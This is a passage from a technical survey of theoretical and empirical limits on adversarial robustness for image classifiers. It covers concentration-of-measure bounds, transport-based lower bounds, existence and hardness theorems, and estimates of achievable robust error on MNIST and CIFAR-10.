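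They also proved a weaker result that holds however high the density peaks. If the region where class c can occur has a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²), and the classifier assigns the class less than half the cube, then at least one point of the class has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. The proof relies on expanding the class itself by ε. Once the expanded region fills more than half the cube, it must include points with other labels. At ε = 10, a class that covers a cube with sides of 0.903 is large enough. But the result guarantees only one vulnerable point, which reveals little about robust error because that depends on how many there are.

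Shafahi and colleagues discussed several ways around their theorems. One is that images may lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube. Such a surface has no volume, so U_c would be infinite. They replied that adding a little noise to every pixel thickens the surface, and the theorem then applies to the thickened data. That makes U_c finite but not necessarily small. A single image with noise of up to 8/255 in either direction on each pixel fills a cube with sides of 0.063. For a class of that size, the 99% guarantee would need an ℓ2 budget of about 52, while opposite corners of the full cube are only 55 apart. A real class contains many images and fills more space, but the theorem doesn't determine how much more.

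Another way to avoid this limit is to let the classifier answer "don't know", since the labelled regions can then be very small. The attacker could no longer force a wrong label on every image, but could still push images into the "don't know" region and make the classifier useless.

### Why the ℓ∞ bound is weak on the cube

The cube theorem gives the same bound for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers with budget ε, even though the ℓ∞ attacker can make every change the ℓ2 attacker can, and many more. The bound is therefore weak at realistic ℓ∞ budgets. At 8/255, it guarantees only that a set filling half the cube expands to at least 53.13% of it.

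A better proof could barely improve this bound, as the half of the cube where the first value is below ½ shows. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reach that half only from points whose first value is below ½ + 8/255, so the set expands to 53.14% of the cube, which is almost exactly what the theorem guarantees.

The same set also gives a dataset on which a classifier has low robust error. Suppose one class fills the half of the cube where the first value is below ½ and the other class fills the rest, so that both have a U_c of 2. A classifier that uses only the first value has a robust error of about 6.3% at a budget of 8/255. With the exact normal tail, the theorem's lower bound on the error is also 6.3%, so no theorem that uses only U_c and the size of the classifier's regions could give a noticeably higher bound.

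The result is very different if the classes depend on brightness. Let one class contain the images whose 3,072 values add up to more than 1,536, and the other class the remaining images. Both classes again have a U_c of 2. The sum has a standard deviation of 16, and an attacker who moves every value by 8/255 can shift it by about 95, allowing for values already near 0 or 1. A classifier that follows the true rule is therefore vulnerable on almost every image. The peak density and the attacker are the same for both datasets, but the signal is in a single coordinate in the first and spread over all coordinates in the second, as with datasets A and B in the Gaussian model.

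Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that the ℓ∞ guarantees are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. The ℓ∞ distance between two points is never larger than the distance along the surface, so the sphere theorem also holds unchanged for ℓ∞ distance. On the sphere, no single coordinate can vary widely across most of the data, which rules out the first of the two datasets above. However, the difference from the cube is partly due to scale, because coordinates on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 0.018 in size, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is more than five times that.

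### When a classifier's own errors expand

The theorems above apply even to a classifier that labels all the data correctly. A second family of results starts from the mistakes a classifier already makes. These results apply the expansion argument to the set of misclassified inputs and show that almost every other input lies close to one of them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. By an isoperimetric inequality, the errors are as far as possible from the average point if they form a single cap around a pole. Even then, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is only about

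Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. A classifier that makes 100,000 times fewer errors is thus little more than twice as hard to attack.

The adversarial examples in this theorem are true errors, because the attacker moves each point along the inner sphere, so it stays in the inner class. This avoids the problem that a change within the budget may also change the correct label.

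The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from the spheres. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but PGD, restricted to the sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The researchers then compared 60 networks of three designs at various stages of training. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows for that rate.

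Yet the robustness limit for this dataset is zero at any ℓ2 budget below 0.15. A classifier that checks whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 makes no errors, and an attacker with that budget cannot push any point across the boundary. One trained network squared values internally, so its boundary was always an ellipsoid. After training on 50 million points, that ellipsoid lay entirely between the spheres, so the network classified every point on them correctly. After training on only one million points, a network of the same design made no errors on 20 million random points, but its ellipsoid was wrong along most of the 500 axes and adversarial examples existed. At budgets below 0.15, the vulnerability therefore comes entirely from training shortfall.

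Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the same relation between error and distance holds for real images. On MNIST they made an artificial set of errors by cutting off 1% of the digits along the direction in which digits vary most, and the average distance to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network made fewer errors, 0.7%, but the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST does not force a classifier with that error rate to be this fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

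Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument from spheres to any space with concentration of measure. Their proof uses the concentration function α(b), an upper bound on the share of inputs that lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. For a classifier that is wrong on a share η of the inputs, they choose a budget b₁ large enough that α(b₁) is less than η.

The b₁-expansion of the errors then covers more than half of the inputs. Otherwise the inputs outside it would make up at least half, and their own b₁-expansion would miss at most α(b₁) of all inputs. The errors make up more than α(b₁), so this second expansion would contain at least one error. That error would lie within b₁ of an input outside the first expansion, which is impossible because every such input is farther than b₁ from every error.

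Once the expansion covers more than half of the inputs, enlarging it by a further b₂ covers all but at most α(b₂) of them. The robust error at the total budget b₁ + b₂ is therefore at least 1 − α(b₂).

For inputs with n independent coordinates and an attacker who may change b of them, Talagrand's inequality gives a robust error of at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/η, where η is the clean error. With 3,072 coordinates and a clean error of 1%, changing about 168 coordinates is enough for a robust error of 99%. Reducing the clean error to one in a million raises that number only to about 238. The bound does not apply to a perfect classifier, because η is then zero.

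This conclusion depends on concentration in the metric that limits the attacker. Many spaces have this property, including the sphere, the evenly filled cube, the Gaussian distribution and every distribution with independent coordinates. It is not obvious that photographs do, because their pixels depend strongly on one another. A picture with independent pixels looks like television static. Mahloujifar and colleagues left whether images are concentrated to later work.

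These theorems prove that harmful changes exist but do not provide a fast way to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) provides one for inputs with independent coordinates. Its attacks run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and they work as long as the clean error is not negligible. On such data, computational difficulty would not protect a classifier with an ordinary error rate.

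### Data from a smooth generator

Independent pixels are a poor model of photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a generator g turns a random Gaussian vector z into an image g(z), as many image-generating networks do. The vector z has d coordinates, usually far fewer than the image has pixels. The important assumption is that g is smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L·t for some constant L, measured in the norm that limits the attacker.

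A classifier of images also divides the space of the vectors z into regions, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies there. If no region holds more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label the attacker can change with a budget η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Rescaling the images so that their average length equals that of z gives a typical image a length of about √d. The change is therefore small relative to the image if L is much smaller than √d.

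More classes make the attack easier. With a budget of L, the more precise form of the theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds on at least 68% of inputs for two equally common classes and 89% for ten. With two classes, this bound is exact if g stretches all distances by the same factor and the boundary between the classes is flat in the space of z.

The altered images in this theorem also come from the generator, so an attacker does not need unnatural-looking pictures. Allowing arbitrary pixel changes at most halves the achievable robustness. Fawzi and colleagues showed this by modifying any given classifier so that it first replaces its input with the closest image the generator can produce. Changing the modified classifier's label with arbitrary pixel changes requires a change at least half as large as the one needed to change the original's label with generated images.

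They also proved that a single change to an image can fool two classifiers. If the two disagree on at most 2% of images and no class is too large, then for at least 79% of images, one change of size 2L switches both labels. An attacker could then develop a change using one classifier and use it against another.

The theorem counts any change of label, even when the true class also changes, so it applies to people as well as machines. If natural images came from a smooth generator with a large d, small changes would alter human judgements for most images. Fawzi and colleagues accepted that if human vision is instead robust to small changes, no such generator can describe natural images. The theorem shows only that smoothness, a high-dimensional z and a robust classifier cannot all go together.

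### Noise levels and error-free classifiers

Dohmatob (2018) unified several of these results under one condition, a transportation-cost inequality, in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*. The inequality requires any distribution that differs little from the class distribution in relative entropy to also be close to it in transport distance. Its constant σ represents the natural noise level within a class. Gaussian classes satisfy the inequality if no direction has a standard deviation above σ. Uniform distributions on spheres also satisfy it, as do smooth transformations of such distributions, including the generator model.

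If a classifier misclassifies a fraction η of such a class, its robust accuracy on the class starts to collapse at an ℓ2 budget of σ·√(2·ln(1/η)). For a clean error of 1%, this threshold is about 3σ, and at twice that budget at most 1% of the class remains safe from attack. The threshold does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical distance between two points of a Gaussian class grows with that number and reaches 78σ in 3,072 dimensions.

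This bound allows robust classifiers when classes are far apart. Suppose the centres of two Gaussian classes are 20σ apart in ℓ2 distance. The best classifier then makes fewer than one error in 10²³, and the threshold is 10.3σ, slightly more than half the distance between the centres. That is roughly how far an attacker must move a typical point to get it across the boundary. Vulnerability at 3σ therefore depends on the 1% error as well as the Gaussian shape.

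A corollary in the same paper extends the theorem to ℓ∞ attackers and lowers the threshold by a factor of √n. The corollary is false in that form. A counterexample is a Gaussian class with σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. According to the corollary, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 leaves a robust accuracy below 1%. But the attacker can raise the first coordinate by only 0.11, so the robust accuracy is 98.7%. The corollary fails because an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget √n times smaller cannot change a single coordinate as much as an ℓ2 attacker, who can put the whole budget into it. The cube theorem's ℓ∞ bound is much weaker because it does not contain this error.

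Dohmatob also reported that the robust accuracy of an MNIST network with 98% clean accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain ℓ∞ budget, and took this as a sign that the theory might apply to real data. But the drop could equally have occurred because training failed to find a more robust network, and a result from one network cannot support a claim about all classifiers.

Dohmatob's later paper, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), removes the need for errors on clean inputs by generalizing the optimal-transport method of Bhagoji and colleagues. The method pairs inputs from one class with inputs from another, equally common class. If the attacker can turn the first input of a pair into the second, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong under attack, because it either mislabels the second input already or mislabels the first once the attacker changes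 it. Every classifier's error rate under attack is therefore at least half the largest share of inputs that can be paired in this way.

If the attacker can move two inputs to the same point between them, pairs up to 2ε apart also count. In the earlier example with five red and five blue inputs on a line, the only such pair is the red input at 4 and the blue one at 5. One fifth of each class therefore has a match, which gives the limit of 10%. The limit depends on how many inputs of one class lie close to inputs of the other, in the metric that constrains the attacker. The argument does not require a sphere, a cube or high dimensions.

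## Theorems that guarantee a robust classifier exists

If inputs of different classes are rarely close together, the pairing argument gives only a very low bound, so a robust classifier may exist. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, and that one does exist if the classes are localized and far enough apart.

### Why robustness requires localization

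The first theorem concerns inputs in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and an attacker with ℓ2 budget ε. Suppose some classifier has a robust error of at most δ. Then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region that fills at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. The proof has three steps:

1. Robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class.
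2. An input of the class is safe only if every point within ε of it also lies in A. Let S be the set of all such points. S holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. The ε-expansion of S still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, Vol(A)^(1/n) is therefore at least Vol(S)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the unit ball. Since A fits inside B, the last term is at least ε·Vol(A)^(1/n), and rearranging gives Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A).

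To apply this to CIFAR-10, we divide every image by 55.4, the length of an all-white image, so that all images fit into the unit ball. The standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 then becomes 0.009. With n = 3,072, S fills at most about 10⁻¹² of A.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. The proof assumes that the data stay at least ε from the edge of the ball, because the attacker cannot leave the ball. Such data lie in a ball of radius 0.991, which has only about 10⁻¹² of the unit ball's volume. They are therefore localized to this degree whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem also shows that S is equally small relative to A. If ten classes have regions of equal size, the bound falls by another factor of ten.

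The contrapositive of the impossibility theorem for the cube gives a similar condition without the assumption about the edge. If a classifier assigns half the cube to a class, the inputs safe at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 fill at most 10.5% of the cube, so a class with low robust error must fit mostly into that 10.5%. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) uses Talagrand's inequality to derive such a condition for attackers who change a limited number of values. If the class is again assigned half the cube and the attacker can change 128 of 3,072 values, the class must fit mostly into less than 1% of the cube. If the attacker can change only 10 values, the theorem places no constraint on the class.

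A classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust without further localization. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, always answering "dog" gives a robust error of 5% at every budget. The region A is then the whole ball, so the theorem requires no more of the dog pictures than the assumption about the edge already does. This exception matters little, because the classifier gets every cat wrong and would have an error of 50% if the two classes were equally common.

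When all K classes are equally common, each has a robust error of at most Kδ, so the theorem applies to every class. For example, if a classifier for ten classes has a robust error of 5%, at least half of each class must lie in a small volume. If the robust error is 10% or more, the theorem still constrains at least one class but no longer all of them.

### Why the classes must also be far apart

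Localized classes can still overlap. In one example from Pal and colleagues, the inputs lie in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, and the two classes are equally common. Class 1 fills a thin slab where the first coordinate is almost zero, and class 2 fills one where the second is almost zero.

The slabs cross however thin they are. Under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a classifier that predicts class 1 whenever the first coordinate is within 0.1 of zero gets practically all of class 1 right. The attacker can make it misclassify the fifth of class 2 whose first coordinate is within 0.2 of zero, so its robust error is about 10%. No classifier can do noticeably better, because the pairing argument matches that fifth of class 2 with a fifth of class 1. Making the slabs thinner shrinks their volume towards zero but leaves the limit at 10%.

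The second theorem therefore adds a condition on distance. For each class k, let S_k be a set that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability mass. If at most γ of each class's mass lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

The classifier outputs k at any point within ε of S_k and farther than ε from all the other sets. Its output elsewhere doesn't matter. If an input lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from every other set, a change of at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so the output stays k. The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs outside their own set, which are at most a fraction δ of each class, and on inputs within 2ε of another set, which are at most a fraction γ.

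This proof uses distances but not volumes, so it relies only on the separation. It also holds for any metric, as Pal and colleagues pointed out in their paper on sparse attacks. For the crossing slabs, it guarantees a robust error of at most about 20%, twice the true limit.

A distance of ε between classes is not enough in general to guarantee a robust classifier, although Pal and colleagues believed that a better construction might reduce the required distance from 2ε to ε. If two equally likely classes each sit at a single point, 1 apart, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move both to the midpoint, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

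### A robust classifier on the sphere

Pal and colleagues constructed an example to show how the impossibility theorems don't apply to such data. It has two equally common classes on the sphere, with distance measured along the surface. In class 1, the distance from a pole P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so the density rises steeply towards P. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere.

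The impossibility theorem for the sphere guarantees nothing about class 1, because the peak density V_c of that class is infinite. Even if class 1 were spread evenly over its cap on a sphere in 100 dimensions, V_c would be about 10¹⁰⁰, which is still too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

The paper's classifier cuts the sphere with a plane along the edge of the cap. At a budget of 0.01, an attacker can make it misclassify the outer tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2, so its robust error is about 5%. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can make it misclassify all of class 1.

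A flat boundary farther from P works better. If the plane cuts the sphere at a distance of 0.6 from P, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot push any point of class 1 across it. Points of class 2 are vulnerable only within 1.1 of P. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in a million are that close, because nearly all of class 2 lies near the equator, about 1.57 from P. This concentration near the equator protects the classifier here, although it makes evenly spread classes vulnerable.

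None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem. Class 1 is exempt from its limit because the class's density is peaked, and class 2 is exempt because the classifier assigns it more than half the sphere. The theorem applies in full to data without such peaks.

### Tasks where the robust classifier is hard to find

The main objection to these results is that a robust classifier may exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Pal and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem provides no general method for constructing one. The sets S_k for cats and dogs may be extremely complicated. Emmanouilidis and colleagues added that nobody knows how to verify the distance condition for real data. They gave a version that can be checked when each class is Gaussian, using ellipsoids around the class centres as the sets.

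In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) distinguished four possible obstacles to obtaining a robust classifier: none may exist, finding one may take too much data, the data may suffice but the computation may take too long, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

They argued that a shortage of data does not explain why robust classifiers are hard to find. Suppose a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier. A learner can measure each candidate's robust error on the training examples and choose the one with the lowest. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, so even 2ᵈ candidates require a number roughly proportional to d. But checking 2ᵈ candidates one by one takes time exponential in d.

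They then constructed a task for which no much faster method seems to exist. The inputs look like Gaussian noise in d dimensions, except along a few hidden directions. Along each of these, the two classes cluster around different, interleaved values, chosen so that each class matches the noise in its average, variance and many higher moments. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can combine them into a robust classifier. The researchers also added one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. An ordinary linear classifier can use this coordinate to predict the label, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference.

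According to the hardness proof, an algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to learn a robust classifier. The proof covers gradient descent and logistic regression, but not nearest-neighbour methods. The robust classifier tolerates changes of at most about √(log d), which is small compared with the inputs' length of about √d.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random strings of bits, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of a large number. Generated strings are so rare that a random string is usually far from all of them, which means a robust classifier exists even for large changes.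 Under the cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can learn such a classifier without knowing the factors.

The researchers stated that the factors also make this classifier fast to run. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that this holds only if the attacker changes a fixed number of bits, however long the string. With more changes, the known method has to try too many possible corrections. They repaired the result with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that errors can be undone. A fast classifier then tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits, but no fast algorithm can learn a robust classifier that does better than guessing. Their proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also constructed tasks in which a robust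 classifier exists but every robust classifier is too slow to run.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest construction, which assumes only that some family of rules is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. The construction takes a rule from that family on strings of n bits, copies each bit 2k + 1 times, and appends the correct answer as a last bit. Without an attacker, the task is trivial because a classifier can read the last bit. An attacker who may flip k bits can corrupt that bit but cannot change the majority in any block of copies, so a classifier that takes the majority in each block and applies the original rule is robust. But anyone who could learn a robust classifier quickly could also learn the original rule quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

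Each of these constructions contains a fragile feature that reveals the label and a robust one that is hard to learn. They prove that the training shortfall can be unavoidable for every fast learner even when the robustness limit is close to zero. They don't prove that this is true of image classification, and Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question for their explanation was whether robust learning is hard on natural data.

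### Later results on data and computation

Recent work strengthens the case that the amount of data needed is not the general obstacle to robustness. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. The result holds for any family of two-class rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The learner trains many classifiers, each on a random half or so of the examples, and takes a majority vote.

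This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs an extra √d examples on Gaussian data. Ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on those data, whereas Hanneke and Shaeiri compared the worst cases over all distributions.

Gourdeau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for the error-region definition, which judges an altered input by its own true label. Suppose the first two bits of every training input are equal. A learner then cannot tell from the data whether the true rule depends on the first bit or the second. If the attacker flips one of them, the two rules give different labels, and no classifier can be correct under both. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, this kind of ambiguity prevents robust learning from a reasonable number of examples for all but trivial families of rules. Under the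 definition that Hanneke and Shaeiri used, the altered input keeps its original label, so the ambiguity does no harm.

Computation remains a problem because Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner assumes a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest robust errors on any given set of examples. Adversarial training only approximates this, and the theorem does not bound the procedure's running time. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that Montasser, in concurrent work, proved that some families of rules require a very large number of calls to such a procedure, however much data the learner has.

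Guarantees exist for some simple tasks. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm for inputs that follow a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak. The learned classifier's clean error is close to that of the best linear classifier, and the share of inputs whose label an attacker can change is at most proportional to the attacker's budget. But the number of examples needed is the input dimension raised to a power that grows roughly as one over the square of the permitted excess error. For an excess error of 10%, that power is on the order of 100, so the result is far from practical.

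Standard training can also fail to find a robust classifier that exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for certain datasets and two-layer networks of any width, trained by an idealized form of gradient descent. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training points. Gradient descent does approach the most robust boundary in this case, but the gap shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Both results concern particular training methods, so a different method might avoid the problem.

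Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn can be turned into a one-way function, and so into a way of encrypting messages. They would be surprised if ordinary image recognition yielded cryptography, so they suggested that robust classifiers for natural tasks are learnable and that researchers just have not yet found the right algorithm. They also pointed out a gap in this argument. The proof applies only if a single fast attacker defeats every classifier that a fast algorithm can learn. A task could be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack needed for each classifier, and yield no cryptography.

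### Human vision as proof of existence

People can recognize slightly altered pictures, which is the usual evidence that a robust image classifier exists. Bubeck et al. and Degwekar et al. both used it this way, and Pal et al. concluded from it that natural image classes must be localized.

The argument assumes that people would withstand the worst change within the budget. Nobody can compute that change for a person the way PGD approximates it for a network, so experiments can show only that people withstand the changes that someone has tried. The theorems also need values for the budget and the robust error. Pal and colleagues noted in their paper on sparse attacks that these are unknown for human viewers, so human vision suggests that images are localized, but we can't use it to determine how strongly.

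We also can't infer much about learning from human vision. If people are robust, then a robust classifier exists and a brain can run it quickly. But a brain has an evolved structure and years of moving images to draw on, so its robustness doesn't show that an algorithm could learn an equally robust classifier from the 50,000 labelled training images in CIFAR-10.

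## Estimates of the limit for real image datasets

Several groups have estimated the robustness limit on real images from samples, mostly of MNIST and CIFAR-10, because neither human vision nor the theorems give a figure for it. For CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget, estimates of the minimum robust error range from zero to about 18% for classifiers roughly as accurate as today's. The leading network has a robust error of at least 26%.

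### Looking for errors that spread slowly

If images form a space with concentration of measure, any classifier with a noticeable clean error is vulnerable on almost every image. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether images form such a space in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set of images that holds at least a chosen share of the data, such as 5%, and whose ε-expansion holds as little of the data as possible. A classifier that is wrong on exactly this set has a clean error equal to the set's share of the data and, under the error-region definition, a robust error equal to the expansion's share.

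The search therefore estimates the lowest robust error among classifiers that misclassify at least a given share of inputs. A classifier that misclassifies fewer could have a lower robust error, so this is not quite the robustness limit.

Nobody can search through all possible sets. For ℓ∞ attackers, the researchers considered only sets that remain after removing a number of boxes from the space:

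1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keep the densest ones.
2. Sort these into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and count the images in it and within ε of it.
4. Change the share of images kept in the first step until the expansion is as small as possible and the region still holds the required share.

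The boxes keep errors away from dense clusters, where one error would be close to many other images. For ℓ2 attackers, the researchers built the error region one ball at a time, centring each ball on a training image.

A search with 40 boxes found a region that contained 5.94% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and 18.13% when expanded by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The researchers also looked for regions whose share of images was about equal to the clean error rate of the leading networks of the time.

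| Dataset and attacker | Network's clean error | Network's robust error | Size of region | Size after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

On CIFAR-10, the region is slightly larger than the network's clean error, but even after expansion it is only a little more than half the size of the network's robust error. Concentration therefore cannot explain most of that network's vulnerability. On MNIST with the ℓ∞ attacker, the expanded region is close in size to the robust error, which Mahloujifar and colleagues took as a sign that the network was near the best achievable robustness.

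A restricted search can miss the best region, so it tends to overestimate the lowest robust error. Fitting the region to a limited sample has the opposite effect. The CIFAR-10 region that grew to 18.13% on test images grew to only 13.69% on the training images used to find it. The researchers proved that the best region of this kind approaches the true optimum if the numbers of boxes and images increase together at suitable rates. With a fixed number of images, adding boxes eventually made the test results worse.

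### Simpler regions with smaller expansions

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space is the set of all images for which a particular weighted sum of the pixel values passes a threshold. For Gaussian data with independent coordinates of equal variance, half-spaces expand least under ℓ2 attacks among sets of equal size. The researchers extended this result to every p above 2, for which the half-space that expands least uses only one coordinate.

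A good half-space uses a weighted sum that varies widely between images but whose weights have small absolute values in total, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't change the sum much. Prescott and colleagues started from the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. They raised the weights in each component to various powers, set the threshold so that the half-space held the required share of images, and kept the half-space with the smallest expansion.

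The half-space method was first tested on Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where the right answer is known. With a budget equal to the standard deviation of a single coordinate, a set holding half the data must expand to cover at least 84.13% of it. The half-space method found a set that expanded to 84.18%, while every set found by the box method expanded to cover all the data. For sets holding 5% of the data, the right answer was 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37% and the box method gave 89.75%.

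The new estimates were also much lower on real images. On CIFAR-10, expanding a region that contained 5.22% of the test images by 8/255 raised its share to only 6.28%. On MNIST, expanding a region that contained 1.25% by an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 raised its share to 1.75%. The MNIST network had therefore appeared close to its limit because of the earlier search.

The expansion of an error region includes the region itself, so for classifiers with a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, the lowest possible robust error is between 5% and roughly 6.3%, apart from sampling error. Concentration therefore adds at most about 1.3 percentage points to the clean error.

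An error region made up of exactly the brightest 5% of photographs would spread this slowly. An attacker who raises every pixel value by 8/255 increases a photograph's average brightness by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so the attacker can push few of the others into the error region. But no sensible training method would produce a classifier that is wrong on exactly the brightest photographs.

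### Errors on ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that the concentration estimates ignore the labels. Relabelling every image at random would make the classification task hopeless but leave the estimates unchanged.

They illustrated the problem with two Gaussian classes. Suppose only one coordinate matters, the classes centre on −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1, and an input's true label is the sign of this coordinate. Among all regions that hold 5% of the data, the one that expands least under an ℓ2 attack is the set of points above 3.28 (or, equally, those below −3.28). With an attack budget of 1, it grows to 19.5% of the data. A classifier that erred only there would fail on the points farthest from the other class, which almost any method gets right. If the errors instead form a band around the boundary,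 where real classifiers tend to fail, the region grows from 5% to 28.2%.

To find the ambiguous images in CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels from many human annotators for each of the 10,000 test images. They scored each image as follows:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of annotators who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If nine out of ten annotators choose the official label "cat" and one chooses "dog", the score is 0.2. An even split between two labels gives 1, and unanimous agreement on a label other than the official one gives 2. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1.

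The images that leading robust networks misclassified had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search for slow-spreading regions but considered only those with an average score of at least 0.17.

For CIFAR-10 classifiers with at least 8% clean error, taking the labels into account lowered the estimated maximum robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The estimated loss of accuracy to the attack, beyond the clean error, therefore rose from about two points to about ten. The best network on the leaderboard at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

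The new figure is more realistic but less general, because the threshold of 0.17 comes from the errors of existing networks. A future classifier might make different errors, which might be less ambiguous on average and easier to keep away from other images. The 82% is therefore an estimated limit for classifiers whose errors resemble those of current networks.

Some of the eight-point drop may also come from the search method. Zhang and Evans built their regions from cubes, placed one at a time using half of the 10,000 test images. Such a search can miss regions that spread more slowly, which would make the limit look stricter than it is.

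### Matching images across classes

The optimal-transport method of Bhagoji and colleagues uses the labels from the start and doesn't need an assumed clean error. It pairs images of different classes that are at most 2ε apart, so a classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack.

Take an invented sample of two 3s and two 7s, with these ℓ2 distances between them:

| | First 7 | Second 7 |
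|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Second 3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

At a budget of 2, images up to 4 apart are in conflict. The only conflicts are between the first image of a 3 and each of the two images of a 7. Both conflicts involve that 3, so only one mistake is unavoidable. A classifier that misclassifies it can be robust on the other three images, so the lowest robust error is 25%.

At a budget of 2.6, images up to 5.2 apart are in conflict, so the second 3 now conflicts with the first 7. The first 3 can then be paired with the second 7, and the second 3 with the first 7. The classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong, so the limit is 50%. Pairing the first 3 with its nearest 7 instead would leave the second 3 without a partner and give only 25%. The calculation therefore requires an algorithm that finds the largest possible number of separate pairs. For two classes, the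 result is the exact limit for the sample, because some classifier makes only that many mistakes.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and horses. They took 2,000 training images from each class, computed the distances between all four million pairs of images from opposite classes, and found the largest matching at each ℓ2 budget. They then compared the resulting limit with the robust error of adversarially trained networks on the same data.

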